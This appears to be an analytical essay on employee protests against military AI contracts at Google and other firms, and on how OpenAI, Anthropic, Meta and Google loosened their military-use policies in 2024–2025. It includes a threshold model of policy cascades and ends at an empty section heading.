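- On April 4, an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, became public. It began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* gives some 3,000 signers and The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* more than 3,100. The number passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).
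- In May, Gizmodo reported that more than a dozen employees had resigned, a figure that Peter Asaro cited in an appeal supporting the protesters.
- On June 1, Greene told staff that there would be no follow-on contract.
- On June 7, Google published its AI principles.
- In March 2019, the contract was due to run out.

Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) mentions "dozens" of resignations, but it was relaying Gizmodo's reporting, so the lower figure is more likely.

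The signers asked Google to cancel the project immediately and to adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Google met neither request in full. Greene let the contract run for nine more months and, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*, pointed out that it had always been an 18-month deal. Google's principles were narrower than the requested policy. They ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care and search and rescue. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers the same day that Google was still doing everything it could for the military within these limits.

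The new principles might have allowed another Maven, since software that flags vehicles in a video is arguably not a weapon. But later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, and Turner attributes that decision to the principles.

If the open letter was the trigger, the decision not to renew came eight weeks later, the stated rule nine weeks later and the end of the work eleven months later. That was much faster than at MIT, where more than four years passed between the first protests and the separation from the Draper Laboratory.

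Google's reasons for leaving Maven seem to have been largely commercial. According to Engadget, Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company. The signers had warned Pichai that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. The contract was also small, and there is no sign that the Pentagon threatened to punish Google for leaving. But napalm was a small business for Dow Chemical too, and Dow kept it. One difference is that Google's critics were the people it needed to write its software, while Dow's were mostly students and clergy.

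### Protests that failed

In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees, for American soldiers. The following February, Microsoft employees asked the company's leaders to cancel it, writing that they had not signed up to develop weapons. Far fewer people signed than at Google. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, publicly refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the elected institutions that protect democracies. In 2021 the Army ordered headsets under a deal worth up to about $22 billion over ten years.

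Much more money was involved than in Maven, and more depended on it. Nadella also answered the employees' principle with another, that companies owe something to the armed forces of a democracy. Google's managers had mostly defended Maven by saying how little it involved, which was hard to maintain once thousands of people had looked into it.

Google's staff failed to stop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide cloud services to Israel's government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down the services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google therefore couldn't quietly let it lapse, as it had with its short Maven contract. Google has said that the work is not directed at sensitive or classified military workloads. In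 April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against the contract, and more dismissals followed.

A month later, around 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. They were roughly 5% of the laboratory, according to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were also about 5% of the staff, as Google's parent company then employed some 85,000 people. The share of staff who sign evidently doesn't determine the outcome.

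Companies can also change their stance after firing protesters. In August 2025 Microsoft fired four employees after protests over Israel that included a sit-in at its president's office. A month later it cut off the Israeli surveillance unit, which was part of what the protesters wanted, though The Guardian's report probably had more influence than the protests.

### Where the influence comes from

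In early 2026, Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to work out how employees could get Google to stop selling cloud services to American immigration agencies, and later how they could keep it from signing an unrestricted Pentagon deal. Google had already ignored a large petition about the immigration contracts. He judged that it would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, because a few people who are hard to replace drive most AI projects. He thought it might be enough for ten of those people, or even one, to quit.

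Turner settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its main AI project, Gemini. Dean was about the thirtieth employee to join Google, and in 2018 he had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Dean's departure could damage Google more than the government could.

Turner explains why a group of senior people may be no stronger than one. Suppose several of them tell Pichai that they will leave if he signs. He can offer some of them a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. Once a few accept, the others no longer know who is still committed, and each concludes that leaving alone would achieve nothing. A single irreplaceable person avoids this problem, but the outcome then depends on what that person is willing to do.

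Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, the AI company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner believes Dean never threatened to resign over Google's own deal, because the signed contract had no binding limits and Turner thinks such a threat would have produced them. That inference is weak, since Dean could have made the threat without success.

Ordinary employees can also gain influence through publicity, which can put off customers and recruits. The Maven protest was still affecting Google's military business eight years later. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant in 2026 to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. The brief that Google researchers signed for Anthropic added to their doubts, and they feared that Google might sign and then back out again.

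### How people who object misjudge one another

People are more willing to sign a letter if they think many others agree with them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States who were looking for work. Most of its results come from the 90 who were in their fourth year or had just graduated.

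Of these 90, 48% had no concern about the military using their labor, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Only 17% thought their field was concerned or strongly concerned. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care, which they say matters to anyone trying to organize workers.

Pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what the others think, can keep a protest from starting. Suppose 30 of the 100 engineers in a department object to an army contract. Each of the 30 will sign a letter only if she expects at least 20 signatures, because a shorter list would expose her. If each believes that only 17 people object, nobody signs, and the lack of a letter seems to confirm that few people mind. If somebody shows them the true number, all 30 sign.

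In February 2026, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart, and everyone in the channel could see the total. Turner noted who had responded and approached them privately about a petition.

The survey is weaker evidence of pluralistic ignorance than the two percentages suggest. Respondents apparently picked the view that best represented the field, rather than estimating what share of the field was concerned, and 17% picked a concerned view. Someone who knew the true figures could reasonably have answered "no concern", since that was the most common view. If everyone had done so, the 17% would have been zero without anybody being mistaken. Testing for pluralistic ignorance properly would require asking each person to estimate the share who were concerned.

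The sample is also small, at 90 people, so the gap between 30% and 17% comes to about a dozen people. Two-thirds of the respondents were in Canada. Abdalla and colleagues recruited them through university departments, professors and Reddit forums, and warn that people who answer surveys without payment tend to be more socially engaged. They say the sample is too small to represent computer science students. It is even less representative of senior researchers at AI companies, who have far more choice of employer.

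Concern had little effect on where the students applied. They ranked ethics last of the six job considerations listed, with an average rank of 5.01, while pay came first at 2.31. About 65% had applied to at least one of five large technology companies. Of those who had applied to a company that did something they were concerned about, 55% said this information made them less likely to apply there. Some respondents who were worried about military use said their decision would depend on the team. Selling cloud services to an army bothered them less than making arms.

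Others wanted to do military work. One wrote that it would be "an honor to serve my country", and Americans made such statements more often. Pluralistic ignorance can hide these views too. In a company known for its protests, an engineer who would gladly work for the army may keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues would despise her for it.

The findings of older studies of people in the industry also differ depending on whom they asked. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its slow and rigid contracting, which he considers one of the biggest obstacles. Abdalla and colleagues cite a 2023 study of working software engineers, who worried about military uses at least as much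 as about privacy or inequality. Managers and engineers may have held different norms. Among the students, military use was one of the lesser concerns, perhaps partly because their courses didn't cover it. A 2020 review of computer ethics courses found it in none of the syllabi.

### What the protests of 2026 changed

At the end of February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Google AI staff petitioned Dean to do all he could to stop any Google deal that crossed the same "basic red lines". Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* reports more than 100 signers. Turner, who wrote the petition, says about 250 people signed it within a day or two.

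OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that Friday. A strong backlash led its chief executive, Sam Altman, to apologize for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promise to renegotiate parts of it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). At least one senior employee resigned, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, so staff pressure doesn't fully explain the response. A lawyer quoted by Nolan thought OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee some protection against mass domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. If the backlash produced that protection, it was the most that protest achieved in any Pentagon AI contract that year.

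On March 9, employees of Google and OpenAI jointly filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. They argued, as experts who worked for Anthropic's competitors, that the company's concerns were legitimate. Eighteen of the signers came from DeepMind. The brief did not stop Google's negotiations, but Turner thinks it delayed them, and the officials' doubts support his view. Google signed about two months after OpenAI.

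Turner spent part of that time on a counteroffer. His 25-page proposal contained contract terms that allowed uses such as missile defense but ruled out untargeted profiling and targeting without human control. It also called for a review body under the chief scientist to advise on contracts, and any decision to override it would appear in a yearly report to AI staff. He sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They never gave him an assessment. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the terms, but he hoped Google would then walk away.

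In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. The signers argued that only a complete refusal could guarantee that nobody would link Google to harmful uses. According to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*, more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on the letter on April 27, the same day that news of the signed deal came out. By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, and Google had told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

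On May 5 DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military. Theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The Verge Today reports that the staff also demanded the right to abstain from projects that violate their moral standards, and were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini.

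Union recognition would not by itself give employees a say over contracts. A public body can compel a British employer to recognize a union, but the compulsory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays. A right to abstain would also leave the Pentagon deal in place, though it could make the work harder to staff. Research strikes would put more pressure on Google if the people who take part are hard to replace.

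The resignations came slowly, with four publicly known in about six months, compared with more than a dozen over Maven in a few weeks. Turner left after Google signed. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security and a self-described pacifist, resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (TechSpot, *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*; Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who had told the BBC that she was ashamed of her work, left DeepMind in October.

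In early August, three months after the contract, Google announced that Dean was leaving and that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chairman. Turner had hoped to threaten Google with this kind of loss, but notes that no public information ties Dean's decision to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) connects the upheaval at DeepMind with those problems. Even if the Pentagon played a part, Dean's resignation came too late to serve as a threat before the signing.

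Liguori, whose campaign produced one concession, had worked on using AI to save energy in power grids. She came to call this work "building the nice face of the devil". When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Project Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting. A senior manager refused, and some of the articles she posted internally disappeared under a rule against aggressive language, according to Breese. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became known, using sick leave and vacation until she resigned in October.

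Her contract included a lifetime ban on disparaging Google, but she spoke to reporters anyway. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who criticize it after they leave. This did not change the military contracts, but it may make the next campaign easier, because former employees can describe what they saw.

### Why Google could sign anyway

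| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified AI work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | More than 4,000 | About 600 at first, later around 1,000 |
| Internal channels | Mailing lists and a company social network | Google had closed many of them |
| What staff knew | Enough to describe the software | Many didn't know a deal existed |
| Competitors in the same work | Microsoft and Amazon, among others | OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon |
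| Risk of refusing | Loss of a small contract | Possible retaliation, as against Anthropic |
| Outcome | Google did not renew | Google signed |

A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened technology workers, and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. She also thinks that Google learned from Maven. It shut down internal mailing lists and its internal social network, where employees could easily see how many others agreed with them. Without that information, workers may underestimate how many colleagues share their views.

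Secrecy also made organizing harder. Google never announced the classified deal to its staff, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not even heard of the letter opposing it. Turner assumes that Google's models run on servers in secure military data centers with no connection back to the company, in which case the engineers who improve Gemini would never learn what it did there. Maven's critics could name the software, the footage and the customer, but critics in 2026 had to object to what a contract permitted, which is harder to publicize. Management could also reassure them. Turner says senior managers told him for weeks that Google would not sign.

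Google had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon than it did in 2018. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that shuts a company out of defense systems, and Google sells cloud services to many government agencies. In 2018 Google weighed angry employees against one small contract. Eight years later it had fewer protesters to fear and a customer that might retaliate. Competition explains less of the change. Nolan writes that Google, unlike in 2018, could point to other companies that had accepted the same terms, but people had made the same argument for Maven. The 2018 signers mentioned that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, and replied that Google's history and its reach into people's lives set it apart.

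Google had also removed its public pledge against weapons work in February 2025. In 2018, staff had shown that Maven conflicted with the company's stated values. By 2026, they had to base their argument on a pledge that Google no longer published.

Google still drops some projects on ethical grounds. Turner learned that the company had stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, and he gives Google credit for it. It is unclear whether staff pressure contributed to the decision. Ethics reviewers can refuse a drone contract because its use is obvious, but they can do little about an agreement that covers any lawful use.

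### Whether staff support helped Anthropic refuse

The same reasoning might explain why Anthropic held out. Researchers who can work anywhere are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and many of Anthropic's joined because of its safety promises. If its leaders had given up the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance to keep a customer, some of those researchers would probably have left. Support from rivals' employees would also have helped, by showing Anthropic that its stance would attract recruits.

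Anthropic said on February 26, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, that it would keep its limits. Google and OpenAI employees filed their brief eleven days later, so it can't have caused the refusal, though it may have helped Anthropic in court and in public.

OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline and promised changes only afterwards, even though its leaders had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits and some of its staff cared enough to protest. Employee concern alone is clearly not enough to stop a company from signing. Anthropic's employees may have been more united, but nobody has published figures that would show it.

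Only four people are publicly known to have resigned from Google over the contract, which suggests that the threat of losing staff was modest, at least there. That count leaves out anyone who left without giving a reason. It also probably understates the danger to Anthropic, a smaller company that recruited people partly by appealing to its principles.

Anthropic also started from a different position. Its existing Pentagon contract already contained the limits, so it was defending terms it had signed, while Google and OpenAI were deciding what to accept in new contracts. More importantly, Anthropic's leaders seem to have wanted the limits themselves. When leaders and staff want the same thing, outsiders can't tell which group determined the result. Staff support probably made it easier for leaders who were already inclined to refuse.

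A case would show that employees can hold a company back on their own if its leaders wanted the contract and gave it up under pressure from staff. The Pentagon deals of 2026 have not produced such a case so far. The nearest example is still Maven, which Greene had defended to employees only weeks before she gave it up.

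## Leaders and competitors: how AI companies reworded their policies in 2024 and 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the pledge that its staff could no longer cite in 2026. It was the last of four leading AI developers to loosen their published limits on military use within about thirteen months. OpenAI went first in January 2024, followed by Anthropic in June and Meta in November. The companies started from different rules and changed them in different ways, though their leaders gave similar reasons, sometimes in nearly the same words.

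### Old wording and new

| Company and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 10, 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use of the service to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example |
| Anthropic, June 6, 2024 | No weapons work and no "battlefield management applications" | Same limits, but contracts may "tailor use restrictions" for some government customers |
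| Meta, November 4, 2024 | No "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same text, but American agencies and their contractors may use the models for defense |
| Google, February 4, 2025 | No weapons meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No list of excluded uses; work should respect "widely accepted principles of international law" |

OpenAI gave up the broadest ban on military use. Shoker, who led the company's geopolitics team for about three years and left in June 2025, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that OpenAI prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021. OpenAI later deleted the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy without announcing it, in a rewrite that it said would make the page clearer. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military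 and Warfare”* (2024) made the deletion public two days later.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that militaries still could not use its technology for weapons or to injure people. But the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, confirmed the work in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) on January 16, and said the company was in early talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Futurism quotes her saying that the old policy was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it ruled out uses OpenAI approved of. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote its rules to allow its Defense Department work. DARPA had announced the contest OpenAI was helping with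 back in 2023, so the company had apparently changed its practice before it changed its written policy.

Anthropic had no general ban on military use. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred customers from designing or using weapons and from managing battlefields, but an officer could have used Claude, the company's model, to summarize supply regulations. A rule against tracking people without their consent was a bigger problem for intelligence agencies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) solved this by letting the company agree on different limits with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

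Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* says the first exceptions allowed foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. The exceptions applied only to models below a certain level of risk, and the bans on weapons, censorship and malicious hacking stayed. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on systems accredited for classified data. They listed uses such as reviewing documents, finding patterns in data and helping officials decide quickly. Palantir, a data company, took over Project Maven after Google left, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Anthropic made this deal without publishing a new policy.

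Meta also left its policy text unchanged. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, announced that it was making its Llama models available to American defense agencies and 14 partner companies, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin. AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) adds that the exception reportedly covered similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 still bans military use, as does the 2025 policy for Llama 4, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licenses.

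Meta's ban was also harder to enforce than the others. Anyone can download a Llama model and run it on their own machines, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company can't see how they use it. The ban therefore mostly restrained people who cared about following the license, such as Lockheed Martin's lawyers.

*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that Google had deleted a whole section of its principles, headed "AI applications we will not pursue". In *Responsible AI*, Google promises to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", almost the same test it used in 2018 for technologies that might cause harm. The deleted list had a separate entry for weapons without any such test, so no benefit could justify them. With the list gone, Google weighs the benefits and risks of weapons as it does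 for any other project. Two weeks later, Senator Markey's office complained in its *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions* (2025) that the company had raised "more questions than answers" about what it would and would not develop.

### Not everyone had been against it

In early 2024, Meta forbade military applications, while Anthropic forbade only weapons and a few other things that armies do. In a common account of these months, the leading AI companies all opposed military use in early 2024 and had all given in a year later. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, for example, wrongly lists Anthropic alongside Meta among the developers that had forbidden military applications.

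Google's 2018 principles were more permissive. They ruled out weapons but allowed other military work, and the company promised to actively look for more of it. So at the start of 2024, two of the four companies had a general ban on military use, while the other two had narrower limits and accepted at least some military work in principle. Counting all four as opponents of military work would overstate how far and how fast the industry moved.

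Policy changes can be rewordings, exceptions or reversals. A rewording changes the text of a rule and may also change what the rule permits. An exception lifts a rule only for chosen customers. A reversal permits what the rule was meant to forbid.

When OpenAI reworded its policy, it dropped its ban on military use but kept its ban on weapons. Anthropic made an exception for a few agencies and a narrow set of tasks. Meta's exception was so wide that it amounted to a reversal for the American government, though the Brazilian or Indian army would still need Meta's permission. Google reversed its stated rule against weapons work. This change did not by itself put Google's AI into any weapon, and the contract that let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose came more than a year later.

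### Who decided, and the reasons they gave

A few executives seem to have made these decisions, with advice from specialists. Shoker knew more about the military than most of her colleagues at OpenAI, but she describes herself as a researcher whom others often asked for "feedback" on the policies. According to OpenAI (2024), its product policy and national security teams led a formal review of each proposed use. At Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president, signed the announcement. Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, defended it to staff, saying that "a lot has changed since 2018", according to HR Grapevine (2025). Anthropic's contract clause leaves the judgment to Anthropic but does not name a person or committee.

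Staff became more involved later, at least at OpenAI. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes listening sessions across the company and an outside expert, David Kris, who helped run the process. This process came two and a half years after the deletion and followed the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon agreement.

Leaders most often justified the changes by arguing that democracies should stay ahead of their rivals in AI. Clegg wrote that American open models should prevail over Chinese ones because the world would probably settle on one standard. In October 2024 OpenAI wrote that democracies should continue to take the lead, guided by "values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Four months later Google wrote that democracies should lead, guided by "core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". Google may have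 drawn on OpenAI's text, or both may have borrowed from how people in Washington talked about AI that winter.

Anthropic argued in its June 2024 announcement, which didn't mention a race, that AI could help elected governments serve their citizens and that early warning of an attack could give diplomats time to prevent it.

Meta had its own reason to look patriotic. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the Chinese army, had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Politicians in Washington called for limits on open models. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) reports that Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the news to argue for a bill that could effectively have stopped American companies from releasing such models. Meta announced its exception three days after the Reuters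 report. Fortune (2024) interpreted Clegg's post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's kind of open-source AI as the right one.

Three days is too short for the report to have caused the partnerships. When Clegg wrote, Oracle was already building a tool for aircraft maintenance on Llama, and Scale AI, a data company, was adapting the model to help plan operations. But the report may well have affected when Meta announced the exception and how it explained it.

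None of the four companies cited a competitor's policy change as a reason for its own. Google came closest when it noted that numerous organizations and governments were now developing AI for fields including national security. Companies have little reason to admit that they are copying a rival, so their silence is only weak evidence that competitors didn't influence them.

### The election and the new partnerships

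The companies' shift toward military work mostly began before Donald Trump won the presidential election on November 5, 2024, although some people connect it with his return. OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their rules months before the vote, and Meta announced its exception the day before it. The Palantir announcement came two days after the vote, but Claude was already running on Palantir's platform by then, so the work must have begun earlier.

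On December 4, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a company that makes military drones. Anduril's release (2024) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that his company supported American-led efforts to make AI uphold "democratic values". But Lazzaro (2024) had reported on October 17, in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, that OpenAI was looking for military customers before the election.

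Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google's new AI principles appeared weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. According to HR Grapevine, Google told staff in the same period that it was changing its diversity programs partly because of Trump's executive orders, but its leaders gave geopolitical reasons for changing the AI principles. They may have meant it, but since the company was adjusting its hiring policy to the new government, it probably also considered how that government would view its pledge on weapons.

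The previous administration had also pushed in this direction. On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the first memorandum on AI and national security, which encouraged agencies to adopt AI to keep an edge over foreign adversaries, as The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* reported. OpenAI published its own approach to national security the same day. The Meta, Palantir and Anduril announcements followed within six weeks.

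### A threshold model of imitation

The companies changed their policies one after another, which looks like imitation. In a threshold model, each company changes its policy once a certain number of others have. Imitation of this kind could produce such a sequence, but it could also easily have failed to. The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed models of this kind in 1978, with a riot as his main example.

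Imagine five companies, Ashby, Brook, Calder, Dunn and Elm, that all ban military customers. Each would like the business but is afraid of standing out, so it will drop its ban only after a certain number of the others have. That number is 0 for Ashby, which needs the money badly enough to go first, 1 for Brook, 2 for Calder, 3 for Dunn and 4 for Elm. When Ashby drops its ban, that is enough for Brook to follow. Those two are enough for Calder, and so on until all five have dropped their bans.

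Now change one number. Brook's engineers have been signing petitions, so its threshold is 2 instead of 1.

| Companies that have moved | Next to move, Brook's threshold 1 | Next to move, Brook's threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ashby | Ashby |
| 1 | Brook | Nobody |
| 2 | Calder | |
| 3 | Dunn | |
| 4 | Elm | |

Ashby drops its ban, as before. Brook and Calder are now both waiting for a second company to do the same, so neither does, and four of the five companies keep their bans.

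In general, when the companies are ordered from lowest threshold to highest, they all move only if the first has a threshold of 0, the second at most 1, the third at most 2, and so on. In the example, the average threshold rose only from 2 to 2.2, a difference that a survey of the five companies' attitudes would hardly have shown. Yet in the first case the whole industry drops its bans, and in the second Ashby looks like an outlier.

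An outside event can restart a cascade that has stopped. Suppose the Pentagon offers contracts so large that every company's threshold falls by 2, to no lower than 0. Ashby, Brook and Calder, which started with thresholds of 0, 2 and 2, would now drop their bans whatever the others did. Once those three have dropped their bans, Dunn and Elm follow. A journalist who saw the bans dropped in two waves could easily write that the companies were copying one another, when most were responding to the money.

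The model leaves out two things that matter for real AI companies. A company can change its policy partway, as Anthropic did, and some rivals have more influence than others.

### Copying or a common cause

The actual sequence resembles a cascade. The four changes came about five months, five months and three months apart. Google, which had been hurt most by a staff revolt over military work, went last, as one would expect of the company with the highest threshold.

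Imitation does not explain the timing of Google's 2025 policy change well. Microsoft and Amazon were already doing military work in 2018, so if Google had only been waiting for enough competitors, it could have moved years earlier. Imitation could still explain the timing if by 2025 Google compared itself only with other developers of leading AI models, but nothing the company has published shows that it did.

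Anthropic's change doesn't look like a response to OpenAI's either. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military use, which Anthropic never had. Anthropic was addressing a problem with its own rules, under which intelligence analysts could hardly do their jobs. The three announcements that followed Biden's memorandum came too close together for each to have caused the next. Arranging a partnership to put a model on classified systems takes more than a few weeks, so the companies were probably negotiating at the same time, without knowing exactly what the others would sign.

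All four companies were dealing with the same customer, the Pentagon. Late in 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, called AI a key part of the Pentagon's approach to innovation, but cautioned that most of the products on offer were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles. The Intercept, which quoted her, also found signs that soldiers were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. During 2024 the models improved and the demand remained. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies that had already mastered the government's complex contracting rules had a head start, which helps explain why an AI company would want a partner like Palantir. The four companies also shared the pressure of rivalry with China.

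A common cause probably explains the changes of 2024 better than imitation does. Google's change in 2025 is the most plausible case of imitation. Three rivals had already changed their policies, Google's justification resembled OpenAI's, and it could point out that others were doing the same. But a new president had also just taken office, and the public record isn't enough to tell whether Google was responding to its rivals or to the new administration.

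### Vague rules and leaders' options

Shoker thinks the companies' policies on military use are deliberately vague. She describes them as incoherent and often changing, which lets a company's leaders preserve what she calls "optionality". They can take a military contract later without breaking the company's rules.

When OpenAI published its new wording in January 2024, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone left the company room to support the rest of a military operation, including command and control. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the system it is part of. By December OpenAI had partnered with a maker of military drones, and it had not needed to reword its policy again to do so.

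Shoker's example is from February 2026, when OpenAI's openly available models appeared in a Pentagon trial of drone swarms. A spokesperson said the use would have to comply with the company's policy. The model was meant to turn spoken orders into digital ones. Whether that counts as helping to build a weapon depends on whether one considers the model alone or the whole swarm, and the policy didn't settle which. She advises readers to pay attention whenever a company describes its technology as "non-offensive", as Google did with Maven.

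Even a careful reader can have trouble interpreting changes in these policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy forbade customers to "utilize" weapons. The 2024 version forbade them to produce, modify, design, market or distribute weapons, but dropped "utilize". Yet when Anthropic announced its exceptions for governments that June, it said that its restrictions on "the design or use of weapons" remained. Perhaps someone was only tidying the sentence and wasn't thinking about military use, but an outsider can't tell.

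Shoker had a closer view than most critics, but her post, as she says, rests on public reporting and her own opinion. She doesn't quote an executive who wanted a rule to be vague. The companies' wording would make sense if leaders wanted to keep their options open, but also if the writers were trying to fit rules for hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have nothing to do with an army, on a single page.

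OpenAI's spokesperson made that second argument in 2024, saying that a principle like "Don't harm others" is broad but easy to grasp and applies in many situations. A precise ban can also forbid too much. The old rule seemed to prohibit a project to prevent suicide among veterans, which hardly anyone who wanted to keep AI out of war meant to stop.

The best case for flexible wording is in the principles OpenAI published in July 2026, which are much more specific than the January 2024 page. The company will not support mass domestic surveillance, or systems that choose and attack targets without appropriate human authorization. But it declines to draw a line between offensive and defensive operations, because the same capability can serve either purpose. It also doesn't rule out help with targeting, but gives such work closer scrutiny. OpenAI expects the principles to become clearer as it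 applies them and builds up "case law".

This argument has some merit. Google wrote its 2018 list with drones with cameras in mind, and could not have foreseen a chatbot that reads intelligence reports. Rules that name particular technologies go out of date, and a company that decides case by case can refuse a project that no list would have prohibited.

The comparison with judges is weaker than it sounds, because courts publish their decisions and the people who bring a case don't rule on it. OpenAI would decide on its own contracts, and it promises to share the resulting precedents with its staff, as far as law and security allow, but not with the public. Much also depends on what "appropriate" means. American policy already requires appropriate levels of human judgment over autonomous weapons, and Shoker notes there is no consensus on what such phrases mean in practice.

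Clear wording would not solve the problem by itself, because what the military may do with a model depends on exceptions and contracts that are mostly not public. Meta's ban on military use is plain, but the company considers requests to depart from it "on a case-by-case basis". Anthropic's policy in 2026 still contains the clause on government contracts. OpenAI has criticized other AI developers for relying mainly on usage policies as safeguards in national security work.

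## The military as buyer: contract terms and the penalty for refusing them

A large customer can negotiate its own terms with a company instead of accepting the general usage policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred two uses of its model, Claude. Seven months later the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both limits, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk.

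### What $200 million can explain

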